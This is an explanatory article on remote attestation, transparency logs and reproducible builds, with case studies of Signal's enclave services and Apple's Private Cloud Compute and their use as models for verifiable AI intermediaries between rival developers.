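# Services that ask outsiders to trust attested code, and what they show about verifiable AI intermediaries

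## What remote attestation proves and what it leaves to trust

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of which program it is running. It matters most to people who have to send private data to a machine owned by a company they do not fully trust. Encryption protects the data on the network and on disk, but an ordinary server holds it in readable form in memory while working on it. Whoever administers the server can then copy the data or swap the program that handles it. Since 2017, Signal, Apple, Meta and Google have each built an online service around attestation so that users would not have to take the company's word. Some researchers now want to use the same technique between parties with far more reason to distrust each other, such as rival AI developers or states.

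A written promise is weak protection because outsiders cannot test it. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, publishes the source code of its server. But moxie0 (2017) acknowledged in *Technology preview*, a post on Signal's blog, that users still had to trust that the server was running that code, since a hacker could alter it to log the address books that users upload, or a government could order Signal to do so. *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post announcing Apple's AI service, describes the same problem with cloud AI in general. Researchers usually cannot verify a provider's claim that it does not log certain data, and a later version of the software may start logging it by accident. End-to-end encryption, which hides a message from the server altogether, does not solve this problem for an AI service, because the model has to read the request to answer it.

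### Measurement and signature

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine that the processor protects, whose memory cannot be read by the rest of the computer or by the owner's administrators. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, which is called a confidential virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the AMD chip encrypts everything it writes to main memory with a key that the hypervisor (the host software that starts and schedules virtual machines) never holds. The hypervisor can still pause the machine or switch it off, so a TEE does not guarantee that the service stays up.

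Encrypted memory on its own would tell a distant client nothing about what is inside. For that the chip takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software that it loads into the TEE. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is meant to be infeasible. On AMD's chips a small separate processor builds the measurement page by page as the virtual machine starts:

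new digest = H(old digest, H(page contents), page address, page type, permissions)

Each step uses the result of the previous step, so the final measurement depends on every byte and on where and in what order the chip loaded it. If the operator (the company that runs the service) changes one byte of the program, the measurement changes. The measurement doesn't cover files that the machine loads after it has started, unless the measured software checks their hashes before using them.

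The chip then writes an attestation report of about one kilobyte, containing the measurement, the versions of the chip's firmware and 64 bytes that the program inside can fill with any data. The chip signs the report with a key derived from the firmware version and secrets fused into the silicon at the factory, so each chip has a different key for each version. AMD signs a certificate for that key, and the certificate can be traced to AMD's root key. The root of trust is the key or chip that anyone relying on these signatures has to trust, in this case AMD's.

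### The client's check

The client is usually an app on a phone. It has to finish its check before any private data leaves the device, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the white paper on the AI features inside that messaging app, lists what a real one does. In order:

1. The client verifies the signature on the report and follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root key. It carries its own copy of that key, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one.
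2. It reads the firmware version and refuses anything below a set minimum, since old firmware may have known holes.
3. It compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
4. It confirms that the key which encrypts the connection belongs to the attested program. The program makes this key pair inside the TEE and places a hash of the public half in the 64 free bytes before the chip signs. The client also sends a random number and looks for it in the signed material, which rules out an old report played back.
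5. It sends the data.

The fourth step is easy to leave out, but without it an operator could forward a valid report from an untouched machine while the connection ended at a different one that copied everything. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a valid server identity and a valid attestation are not enough if they belong to different endpoints, and describes a tool for tying the two together.

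In the services that publish their releases, the approved list in the third step is a public log, and the whole decision shrinks to one rule:

accept = signature valid AND measurement in the log

"Signature valid" here means that the certificates, firmware and connection key have all passed their checks. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) state the same rule for Apple's service. They built two programs that satisfy it, although one secretly keeps data, because checking a program's identity does not establish how it behaves.

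### What a valid signature assumes

When the signature checks out, the client knows that a genuine chip with a certain firmware version started a certain set of bytes. Asad and colleagues point out that the client still does not know whether the program has bugs or whether an attacker broke into it after it started. Data may also leak through a side channel, which means through timing, memory access patterns or power use rather than the program's output.

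The guarantee also requires all the hardware, firmware and software it relies on, called the trusted computing base, to work correctly. For an AMD machine, this base includes AMD's factories, its custody of the root key and the firmware of its security processor. That firmware has already failed once, when researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP chips derive their signing keys. An attacker with that secret can forge reports for any firmware version. The first two steps of the client's check can't detect such a forgery, because the signature is real and the attacker chooses the version. A patch has since closed the initial way in.

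The design also trusts whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it physically. This assumption is awkward because in a commercial cloud the same company normally houses the machine and runs the hypervisor, which the design treats as hostile. As a result, a party may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not an identical device in someone else's hands, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet standards body's general description of attestation.

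Attestation's guarantees also depend on who owns the root key. A company that rents or buys AMD servers cannot sign a false report without AMD's help or a flaw in AMD's chips. Apple designs its own chips, and the security firm Trail of Bits observed in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

### The transparency log

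If the operator alone kept the list of approved measurements, it could briefly approve a doctored program to target one user, then delete the entry. A transparency log is a public record to which entries can only be added. The usual design comes from the web, where it was created to help browsers catch authorities that issue false website certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies this design.

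The log hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash is left, which the log signs. Suppose a log has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, and a client wants proof that entry 3 is there, called an inclusion proof. The log sends the hash for entry 2, the hash that covers entries 0 and 1, and the hash that covers entries 4 to 6. The client hashes entry 3 itself, then hashes the result together with the hash for entry 2. It combines that result with the hash for 0 and 1 in the same way, and then with the hash for 4 to 6. If the final hash matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log.

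Each step up the tree doubles the number of entries covered, so proofs stay short as the log grows. In a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) releases, proving that one release is included takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, compared with about 34 megabytes for the full list of hashes. A consistency proof shows that today's tree still contains yesterday's tree unchanged, which lets anyone who saved an old root detect a deleted or rewritten entry. For the same log, it needs at most 21 hashes.

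Suppose an operator compiles a version of its program that copies one journalist's requests. This version has a new measurement. If the operator leaves the measurement out of the log, the journalist's phone refuses to connect. If the operator logs it, the phone connects, but the public log permanently includes a release that the operator never announced.

The log does not itself block a bad release. Laurie and colleagues say that logging certificates lets interested parties detect a bad one but leaves the response to them. Each log entry is only a hash, which does not indicate whether the release is any good, so somebody has to watch the log, obtain the program behind each new entry and inspect it. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a phone can send data to a release that no outsider has yet inspected.

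A dishonest log can also show the journalist's phone a tree that includes the bad release and show everyone else a tree without it. Both trees pass every proof, so only comparing roots between clients would reveal the split. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem outside their specification and treat each log as a trusted third party. Meta openly relies on such trust. Its log is a simple list kept by the network company Cloudflare, with no hash tree, and the phone checks Cloudflare's signature on each measurement.

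### From the hash back to the source code

People read source code, while the chip measures the compiled program. A reproducible build lets people check that the program was compiled from the source code they read. In the standard wording of Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result.

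Ordinary software often fails this test for trivial reasons. The compiler may write the name of the programmer's folder into the program, archives record file owners and permissions, and a parallel build can emit its parts in a different order each time. Any one of these differences changes the hash. The maintainers of the Go programming language removed ten causes of variation before their tools gave identical output on every machine, in version 1.21 (August 2023), according to the blog post *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026).

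If the build is not reproducible, published source code is weak evidence of what the operator runs. A researcher who compiles it gets a hash that does not match the log, and cannot tell whether a stray folder name or a back door caused the mismatch. The operator could publish clean code, run something else, and still satisfy the acceptance rule.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how an outsider's knowledge of attested code depends on what the operator releases. If the source is open and the build is reproducible, anyone can compute the expected measurement from the source. If the operator releases only the compiled program, anyone can still compute the measurement, but they must study machine code to learn what the program does, which is slower and more prone to error. If the operator releases neither, the client learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the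 TEE" and must trust the supplier about what the code does. Signal's enclave had open source code and a reproducible build from the start.

Operators who will not publish their code can use a newer option, the attestable build. The compiler runs inside a TEE, and the chip signs a statement that source code with one hash produced a program with another hash. Outsiders then need to be able to inspect the compiler's environment, and a compromised compiler would defeat the scheme.

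### A go-between that each side can check

A verifiable AI intermediary is an AI system that examines private information for parties that distrust each other and reports an agreed kind of answer, using software that each party can check. Suppose two AI developers have promised each other not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power, but neither will show the other its training records. They choose a model that both have examined, place it in a TEE, and agree to ask it whether any run in either set of records went over the limit. The system can output only "yes" or "no". Each developer carries out the client's check remotely, then sends its records encrypted to the attested program, and both receive the answer. If the answer is "yes", a developer that kept its promise knows that the other did not.

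The idea of using a model in this role comes from *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025). Several parties hold private inputs and want to compute an output from them that is correct and reveals nothing else about anyone's input. They agree in advance on the model, the prompt and the limits on input and output, and the model must keep no memory of what it has read. Cryptographers can already do this for simple functions, such as which of two people is richer, and can prove that the method is safe, but they have no practical method for questions that require reading thousands of untidy documents. A model can answer such questions, but with a weaker guarantee, because there is no mathematical proof that the environment will stay secure or that the model is competent. The alternative is a human institution that sees everything. According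 to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), AI companies may resist ceding that much control, and an unbiased institution is also difficult to find.

The closest working precedents for verifiable AI intermediaries are attested services, online services whose clients check a remote attestation before sending data. They already do the mechanical part of an intermediary's job for large numbers of people. A program on someone else's computer reads unencrypted private information, and strangers verify remotely which program it is. At Apple and Meta, that program includes a large language model. Security researchers have also had years to attack these systems, unlike designs that exist only on paper.

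A WhatsApp user who asks for a summary of unread messages can check it against the messages. The two developers cannot do this, since each is barred from the other's records, so they have to rely on the model's judgement. They would also need to inspect more of the system. Shumailov and colleagues point out that running such a model inside a TEE in practice restricts the parties to models with public weights and to open-source infrastructure, because full attestation is otherwise impractical or impossible. Meta logs the hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps the contents private. A user who wants a summary may not mind, but a developer about to hand its training records to a model chosen by a rival would have only a hash to inspect.

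## Signal's contact discovery from 2017: an enclave on the server

When someone installs Signal, the app has to find out which people in the phone's address book also use it, a task called contact discovery. Many messaging services upload the address book and keep it, so the company has a record of whom its users know. Signal wanted to return the matches without being able to read the address book, so in September 2017 it announced that it would do the matching inside an enclave.

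Signal's earlier method gave little protection. The app calculated a SHA-256 hash of each phone number, truncated it and sent it to the server, which compared it with the hashes of registered numbers and returned the matches. A hash function can't be run backwards, but there are few enough phone numbers to hash every one. Ten-digit American numbers allow at most ten billion combinations, so a computer that hashes ten million numbers a second can hash them all in about 17 minutes and then look up any hash. User names and email addresses have the same weakness, as moxie0 acknowledged. moxie0 also rejected several purely cryptographic methods as unworkable here, including private set intersection, in which two parties find the entries that their lists share without showing each other the rest.

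### Turning SGX around

Intel introduced SGX in 2013 partly to support anti-piracy measures, according to The Register's *Signal taps up Intel's SGX to (hopefully) stop contacts falling into hackers* (2017). A film company could check remotely that an enclave on a customer's computer held the official player before streaming a film to it. The enclave protected the film from the computer's owner. Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's founder, who later built an AI service called Confer, reversed these roles. Signal would run the enclave on its own server and users would check it, so that the enclave protected their data from Signal.

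A session goes as follows:

1. Signal's server starts the matching program in an enclave and gives it access to the list of registered numbers.
2. The app opens an encrypted connection that passes through the server's operating system and ends inside the enclave.
3. The app checks the attestation, including the measurement, which Intel calls MRENCLAVE.
4. The app sends the numbers in the address book, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
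5. The enclave looks for matches, encrypts the result and returns it to the app.

Signal writes the expected measurement into the app itself, whereas Apple and Meta use a log. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement for Signal's key recovery service. Each release of the app lists the measurements, platform versions and server settings it accepts, and the app disconnects if it finds anything else.

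Signal's enclave builds are reproducible, so outsiders can check the listed value against the source. For example, the build in *SecureValueRecovery2*, the repository for Signal's key recovery service, creates a Docker image (a packaged copy of the build environment) and compiles the enclave inside it, so that everyone uses the same tools.

Writing the measurement into the app makes upgrades slow. Each new version of the enclave has a new measurement, so people must update the app before they can connect to it. Connell and colleagues say that a release takes about 90 days to reach all users, and Signal has to run the old and new enclaves side by side until then. Users also have to place more trust in the app, because a doctored app could accept any enclave. Signal publishes the app's source code, but its guarantees still depend on the released app being honest.

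### What an administrator can see in encrypted memory

SGX encrypts the enclave's memory, but whoever controls the operating system can still see which addresses the enclave reads and writes. An administrator can make every access cause a page fault, which reveals the address to within 4 kilobytes. Someone with physical access can attach a device to the memory bus and narrow the address down to a single cache line, the small block of memory a processor fetches at once.

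These addresses are enough to reveal a user's contacts. If the enclave keeps the registered numbers in a hash table, it stores each number in a slot calculated from the number itself. Looking up a contact touches that contact's slot, so an administrator who knows the layout can read the address book from the list of slots. The administrator can easily learn the layout by watching the enclave build the table, since the server supplies the registered numbers, or by submitting known numbers and noting where each lookup lands. In 2017 SGX also offered only 128 megabytes of encrypted memory, too little for the full list of users, so much of the table would have been in ordinary readable memory.

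The same leak would matter to the two AI developers in the earlier example if a program searched one developer's records on a machine the other controlled.

### A scan that touches every entry

A program can hide which entry in a list it is looking up by reading the whole list. Doing this separately for each contact would be far too slow, since checking an address book of 300 contacts against a billion users would take 300 billion reads. Signal's 2017 design instead batched requests from many users, put all the submitted contacts into one small hash table, and went through the list of registered users once, looking up each number in the table. An administrator would see the enclave read every registered number in order, whatever the address books contained.

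That moved the problem to the small table. If the enclave filled it in the normal way, an administrator could see which slots received a contact and then, during the scan, whether each registered number led to a filled slot. To prevent this, the enclave built the table very inefficiently. For each group of slots, called a bucket, it went through every contact in the batch and wrote it either into the bucket or into a dummy position on the same cache line. Every bucket's cache line therefore received the same number of writes. The enclave also wrote a result after each comparison in the scan, whether or not it found a match.

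A small leak remained. A bucket had room for 12 contacts, so if 13 registered numbers pointed to the same bucket, an administrator could tell that the batch did not contain all 13, but not whether it contained any of them.

### Oblivious RAM

Signal replaced the scan in 2022. *Technology Deep Dive* (gconnell, 2022), a post on Signal's blog, explains why. The scans used a lot of processor time, which Signal, a nonprofit that depends on donations, had to pay for. They also required complicated batching, and Signal needed a larger database to let users hide their phone numbers.

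The replacement uses oblivious RAM, a layer between a program and its memory. The program reads and writes as usual, and the layer moves the data around so that the addresses an outsider sees reveal nothing useful. Signal built its own version of the method described in *Path ORAM* (2012). Marlinspike had considered the method in 2017 and rejected it because it worked best with a small number of keys that had large values, and Signal had a huge number of keys with no values. He thought the variant for data like Signal's scaled badly.

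Path ORAM stores data in a binary tree of blocks. It assigns each block a leaf, and the block can sit anywhere on the path between that leaf and the root. In a tree with four leaves, L1 to L4, a program might want block B1, which is assigned to L3. The layer copies every block on the path from the root to L3 into a small temporary store called the stash, and scans the whole stash to find B1. It then assigns B1 a new leaf at random, say L4, and writes the stash back along the same path to L3. B1 can go into the root or the node just above L3 and L4, since both are also on the path to L4. Any block that doesn't fit stays in the stash until a later access.

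The next time any user looks up the same contact, the layer reads the path to L4, so an attacker who looks up a number and records the addresses cannot recognise a later lookup of the same number.

The cost is easy to estimate if each block holds one contact and each node holds one block, which gconnell treats as the worst case. A binary search through N sorted numbers takes about log2 N steps. Each step reads a path of about log2 N nodes and writes it back:

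accesses per lookup = log2 N × (log2 N + log2 N) = 2 (log2 N)²

With 16 registered users, this takes 4 × (4 + 4) = 32 accesses, more than the 16 needed to read every entry. With 1,024 users, it takes 200 accesses instead of 1,024. With a billion users, it takes 30 × (30 + 30) = 1,800 instead of a billion, about 555,000 times fewer by gconnell's count.

That last figure overstates the gain, because the 2017 service shared each scan among a whole batch of contacts. With a batch of 100,000, scanning a billion users takes 10,000 reads per contact. Building the small table adds at least 8,300 or so writes per contact, because the enclave writes every contact once for each bucket and a bucket holds 12. The total is roughly 18,000 steps per contact, about ten times the Path ORAM figure. A larger batch means fewer reads per contact but more writes. These counts are only a rough guide to speed, because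 some steps are much quicker than others and Path ORAM also has to work out where each block should go.

Path ORAM still needed far fewer servers. *EnigMap* (Tinoco, Gao and Shi, 2023), which presents a research system for the same kind of lookup, reports that Signal used 500 servers for the batched scan in 2017 and 6 for Path ORAM in 2022.

### A backup secret behind a short PIN

Signal's second use of enclaves came from its plan to let people talk without revealing their phone numbers. Usernames aren't stored in the phone's address book, so someone who lost a phone would lose those contacts too. Signal could keep an encrypted copy of them on its servers, but the user would need a way to recover the key. Most people can remember a four-digit PIN, but there are only 10,000 of these, so anyone holding the encrypted copy could try them all within minutes.

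jlund (2019), in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, described Signal's solution. The app runs the PIN through Argon2, a deliberately slow function, and derives two values from the result. It then mixes one of them with 32 random bytes, called c2:

stretched key = Argon2(PIN)
login value = HMAC(stretched key, "Auth Key")
c1 = HMAC(stretched key, "Master Key Encryption")
master key = HMAC(c1, c2)

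HMAC is a hash function that also takes a key. The app can recalculate everything except c2 from the PIN, and an enclave on Signal's server holds c2 along with the login value and a count of the remaining guesses. With a limit of five wrong guesses, an attacker has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. An attacker who tried this on ten million accounts would still guess about 5,000 PINs, so the limit protects one person much better than it protects everyone at once. People also tend to choose PINs that are easier to guess than random ones.

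The guess count is the hard part to protect. If the enclave stored it on disk, even encrypted, the operator could copy the disk, use up the guesses, restore the old copy and start again. Signal therefore keeps the data only in the enclave's memory. Because a power cut would erase that memory, several enclaves hold copies, and each checks the others' attestation before sharing data. If a copy could accept guesses before updating the others, an operator could start 1,000 copies, cut them off from one another and use a full set of guesses on each. Signal prevents this with Raft, a protocol in which a majority of the servers must record each change before it takes effect.

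### Green's criticism

In 2020 Signal began asking users to set a PIN, and eventually blocked the app until they did. In July 2020 the cryptographer Matthew Green published *Why is Signal asking users to set a PIN* on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He called the design elegant but argued that it relied entirely on SGX to protect anyone with a weak PIN. An attacker who could read the enclave's memory would get c2 and a value derived from the PIN, and could then try all 10,000 four-digit PINs on another computer with no limit on guesses.

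Green also pointed out that an enclave hands over its whole database to any machine that proves by attestation that it is running the same program in a genuine SGX chip. An attacker who extracted the attestation key from any one Intel processor, and also gained control of Signal's systems, could sign a report for a fake enclave and have the database sent to it. Researchers had already extracted such keys twice. Green said that at almost any time in the previous two years, academics he knew had been sitting on at least one serious unpatched SGX flaw, and he assumed that better-funded attackers could find such flaws too.

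Green also objected to the lack of choice. Many people he spoke to thought the PIN protected the phone or guarded against account theft, and did not realise that it started a backup. Green got rid of the prompt by choosing the simplest PIN the app would accept. Signal soon added an option to disable the PIN, which he called a start. He predicted that Signal would extend the system from contacts to message backups.

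*SGAxe*, by van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, describes one of the signing-key extractions, which was weeks old when Green wrote. The attack builds on CacheOut, which reads an enclave's data as it passes through the processor's internal buffers. The researchers used it against the quoting enclave, the Intel program that signs attestation reports. They recovered the key that protects that enclave's stored secrets and used it to decrypt the signing key. As a test, they signed a report with the text "This enclave should not be trusted" in its measurement field, and Intel's verification server accepted it as genuine.

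CacheOut works even when the enclave is idle, so precautions inside the program can't stop it. As a precaution, Signal's build tool had inserted an instruction before every conditional branch in the recovery enclave to stop the processor from running ahead on a guess, which made the code much slower. These instructions help against attacks that depend on what the enclave is doing at the time.

Van Schaik and colleagues then analysed Signal's two services, without attacking its servers. A dishonest operator with the extracted key could run contact discovery outside SGX, sign a false report identifying it as the published program, and collect the address books. The memory scan would not protect them, because there would be no enclave. With secure value recovery, the operator could obtain c2 and guess PINs without limit. The key did not have to come from one of Signal's own machines.

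The same paper found a weak point in how Signal handled responses from Intel's server. For chips exposed to a related attack, newer versions of the server returned a warning that the enclave might need extra protection in software, rather than a plain "OK", and Signal's code treated the warning as an OK. This is a reasonable policy for an enclave whose published code includes the protection, but it also lets through a forged report that carries the warning. Intel issued a microcode fix in June 2020, but its server kept accepting the extracted key for about a month after the researchers published, because owners of SGX machines first had to install updates.

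More attacks on SGX followed, including ÆPIC Leak, which researchers described in 2022. It could read data and keys from enclaves on a newer generation of Intel chips. Techzine used Signal's contact discovery as its example of a service that relied on SGX. The example shows the risk to Signal's users, but it is not evidence of an attack on Signal.

### Spreading the secret over three chip makers

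Signal's main answer was to stop depending on one kind of chip, a long-term aim it had already stated in the 2019 post. The second version of secure value recovery, SVR2, still ran only on SGX, but it used Intel's newer attestation system and could replace failed servers automatically. The security firm NCC Group audited its deployment. The third version, SVR3, puts one group of servers on each of three platforms: Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP in Google's, and Amazon's own enclave technology, Nitro, in Amazon's.

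SVR3 uses an oblivious pseudorandom function because copying the old design onto all three would have made things worse. A break in any one would have exposed the value that the old enclave used to check the PIN. In SVR3, the server holds a secret key and the app holds the PIN, and together they calculate a scrambled value that only the app learns. The server learns neither the PIN nor whether it was correct. The app needs answers from all three groups to rebuild the user's secret, and each group deletes its key for that user after a fixed number of requests, though the app can reset the count.

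Connell and colleagues prove a limit on the number of guesses. If there are n groups, each answers u requests and an attacker must get answers from t + 1 groups for each guess, then:

maximum PIN guesses = nu / (t + 1), rounded down

In SVR3, n is 3 and t is 2, so recovery requires all three groups and the attacker gets exactly u guesses. If any two groups were enough and each answered ten requests, the attacker would get 15. Requiring all three also means that losing one group blocks recovery for everyone who needs it at that moment. Signal openly accepts this and would rather lose every secret in the system than leak one. Someone who broke all three platforms at once would still have to guess the PIN, but a computer can make 10,000 guesses quickly.

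SVR3 also guards against a cloud company that tampers with its own machines. Someone with physical access could return part of a server's memory to an earlier state to restore used guesses, and ordinary Raft gives no protection if the leading server is rolled back this way. Signal's version requires five of the seven servers in a group to agree on each change. Any two sets of five share at least three servers, so if an attacker rolls back two, at least one of the shared servers still has a record of the guess. Later attacks on the memory bus, published in 2025, made this kind of physical access a more practical concern.

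In a test system sized for ten million users, SVR3 cost a quarter of a US cent per user per year and took an average of 365 milliseconds to store or recover a key.

It is less clear how widely Signal has used SVR3. At publication in July 2024, the company had rolled out part of it to millions of people and was still deploying the rest. According to that year's *Releases* notes, Signal's shared app library added SVR3 support for all its apps. In January 2025, Signal removed a field for SVR3 credentials from its server code, calling the field deprecated but giving no reason. The removal suggests Signal changed course but does not prove it.

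Signal later added message backups, as Green had predicted, though on terms closer to what he wanted. The backups are optional and, according to the announcement quoted in *Secure Signal Backups*, depend on a 64-character recovery key that the device generates and never shares with Signal's servers. The key is far too long to guess, so a broken enclave would not expose the messages by itself. A variant of secure value recovery called SVR-B supplies an additional token for decrypting a backup, according to the July 2025 notes in Signal's *Releases*. Green also seems to have softened his view of the approach. Cryptography Engineering's *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* lists Signal's system among the "reasonable solutions" to guessing attacks, along with splitting the server among several parties.

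Splitting works well for a key because no server needs to see the whole of it. But in contact discovery some program has to compare the actual numbers, and Signal still runs it on SGX alone. The AI intermediary in the earlier example has the same difficulty, because the model has to read the records. The two developers could run the model on three makers' chips and compare the answers, which would make a false answer harder to produce. But each chip would then hold a full copy of the records, so a break in any one chip would be enough to leak them all.

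### The flaws of 2026

In 2026 the security firm V12 found two serious flaws in the contact discovery enclave. Both were mistakes in Signal's code, and exploiting them did not require a flaw in Intel's chip. CyberInsider reports that V12 built working attacks and tested them on the same type of SGX hardware that Signal uses in Microsoft's cloud.

The service divides its database into parts and assigns a worker thread to each, but the enclave did not stop the host computer from starting two workers on the same part. By timing them carefully, a hostile host could make the enclave write into memory it had already released, and use this to read any of the enclave's memory. The other flaw was that the enclave checked whether a connected app's record was valid and marked the record as in use in two separate steps. A host could pause the program between the steps, swap in its own record, and run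 its own code inside the enclave. In both cases V12 extracted the private key that protects the connection with users' apps. With that key, the host could pose as the enclave and decrypt the address books that people sent.

Only someone in control of the server could have exploited either flaw, but that is exactly the person the enclave is supposed to keep out. The attestation would have remained valid because the bugs were in the published program itself. An outside firm could find them because the code was open source. The program is also small compared with the software needed to run a large language model, and it only compares phone numbers.

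Signal fixed both flaws inside the enclave. The enclave now allows only one worker for each part of the database, and it checks and marks a record in one step that the host can't interrupt. CyberInsider says users don't need to do anything. However, the repaired enclave has a new measurement, so any app that lists only the old one must update before it can connect.

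## Apple's Private Cloud Compute in 2024: publishing every production release

Signal's enclave only compares phone numbers, whereas Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs a large language model that can read people's emails and notes on Apple's servers. Apple announced PCC in June 2024, promising that outsiders could inspect the software, and opened the service that October. PCC handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, when a job is too demanding for the device. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found, for example, that a Mac running macOS 15.4 could proofread or rewrite text by itself but needed PCC to summarise it.

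SGX hides one small program from the rest of the server. Apple instead built whole servers around its own chips, wrote a cut-down operating system for them, and included all the server's code in the attestation. This makes the trusted computing base much larger than Signal's, but leaves no untrusted operating system on the machine that could spy on the program. Signal writes the accepted measurements into its app. Apple's phones instead check a public log, and Apple publishes the program behind each entry.

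### Five requirements and how Apple enforces them

Apple set five requirements for PCC. One is stateless computation, under which PCC uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards. The program that runs the model deletes the data when it has replied, and Apple added two safeguards in case some data survives. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the chip, makes new random keys for the server's data volume at every restart and never saves them, so nobody can read what the volume held before. The server also regularly replaces the areas of memory that handle requests. Between restarts, the guarantee still depends on the program deleting what it should.

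Trail of Bits pointed out that this requirement can hold only if Apple never uses PCC to train models, because a model's weights retain traces of its training data. Apple's announcement mentioned only running models. Trail of Bits thought Apple still had to say whether it would train models there in future, and warned that the company could easily start doing so.

Apple's next requirement, which it calls enforceable guarantees, is that technical limits rather than staff rules should protect the data. In an ordinary cloud service, the load balancer that spreads requests over the servers often decrypts the traffic, so an engineer fixing a fault there can end up recording thousands of requests. PCC's load balancers have no key to the requests. Each server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The Secure Enclave loads the list so that nothing can change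 it while the server is running.

This rule also excludes just-in-time compilers, which much AI software uses to generate faster machine code as it runs. Trail of Bits approved, because attackers have often used flaws in such compilers to run their own code. Its reviewers were less sure about the graphics processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. Apple wrote the model's control software in Swift, which prevents many memory errors, but probably wrote the graphics code in Metal, which does not. Earlier in 2024, Trail of Bits had published LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one user of a graphics processor read the answers a model was giving to another. Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable to it when PCC was announced.

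The requirement of no privileged runtime access concerns Apple's own engineers. In the talk *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Mortensen (2025), who founded a company that builds a similar service, explains that administrators who are told not to log in to a server still can, unless the company removes the login program. PCC servers have no remote shell or debugging tools, and nobody can switch them into the mode that developers use for testing. They also have no general logging system, so only logs and metrics with a structure defined in advance can leave the machine.

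This makes maintenance harder for Apple, because its engineers lose the tools they would normally use to find a fault. Trail of Bits added that Apple might not notice if people's requests drifted away from what the model had learned and the model's answers got worse. The reviewers also wanted Apple to publish the structure of the logs, since nobody could otherwise judge what might leak through them.

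Non-targetability means that an attacker who breaks into a few servers should not be able to choose whose data they receive. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might get hold of a server and read what it is processing, so it tries to make such attacks rare and of little use against a particular person. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors them. The rest of the protection comes from how the phone sends its request.

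The last requirement, verifiable transparency, means that researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that Apple's production servers run that same software.

### From the phone to the server

Apple doesn't charge for PCC, so it has to keep strangers from using it, preferably without learning who sent which request. Dittmar and colleagues describe how it does this with two kinds of token. The phone first shows Apple's identity service that it is entitled to use PCC, and receives an eligibility token. It then exchanges this token with another Apple service for a batch of one-time tokens, each meant to authorize one request. Apple limits how many one-time tokens it hands out and can block an eligibility token that someone abuses.

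Apple signs both kinds with blind signatures. Mortensen compares them to coins in an arcade: a customer buys coins at the counter, and a machine accepts any genuine coin without knowing who bought it. In the RSA version that Apple uses, the signer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The phone chooses a token m and a random number r, and hides the token before asking for a signature:

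blinded token = m × r^e mod n
signed blinded token = (blinded token)^d mod n
signature = signed blinded token × r⁻¹ mod n

"Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The secret exponent d cancels e, so signing turns r^e back into r, which the phone can remove. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, but a toy key with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 shows the steps. The phone picks the token 2 and the random number 7, calculates 2 × 7³ = 686, and sends Apple the remainder, 26. Apple signs 26 and returns 5. The phone multiplies 5 by 19 and takes the remainder, 29. Multiplying by 19 undoes the 7 because 7 × 19 leaves a remainder of 1. Anyone can check the signature, since 29³ divided by 33 leaves 2, the token.

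Apple saw only 26 and 5. When it later receives the token 2 with the signature 29, it can tell that it signed the token but not when or for whom, because almost any other token could also have produced 26 with a different random number.

Blind signatures hide the account but not the phone's network address, so the phone sends its traffic through a privacy relay, which Mortensen identifies as Cloudflare. The relay sees the address but can't read the request, and Apple's machines handle the request without seeing the address. This works as long as Apple and the relay don't share records. It doesn't hide identifying details in the request itself, such as the user's name in an email they want summarized, and Trail of Bits saw practically no way to filter these out.

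With its tokens ready, the phone makes a request as follows:

1. Through the relay, it sends the load balancer a short description of the request, with enough detail to choose a model and nothing that identifies the person.
2. The load balancer answers with a list of servers that are likely to be free.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and drops any server whose measurements don't match a release in the log.
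4. It encrypts the request and then encrypts the request key separately for each server that passed.
5. It sends the encrypted request with a one-time token, which a gateway at Apple's end checks.
6. One of the chosen servers recovers the request key, using a private key that its Secure Enclave never releases. It decrypts the request, checks the eligibility token inside, runs the model, and deletes the data after replying.

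Apple put the eligibility token inside the encrypted request so it could act against abuse later. Dittmar and colleagues found that the servers did not enforce all the token rules.

When a large model needs several servers, a server checks the attestations of the others on the phone's behalf, so the phone does not itself check every machine that may handle the request. Apple calls this transitive trust. It has its own chapter in the Security Guide, Apple's technical manual for PCC, according to a 2026 copy of the contents page by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

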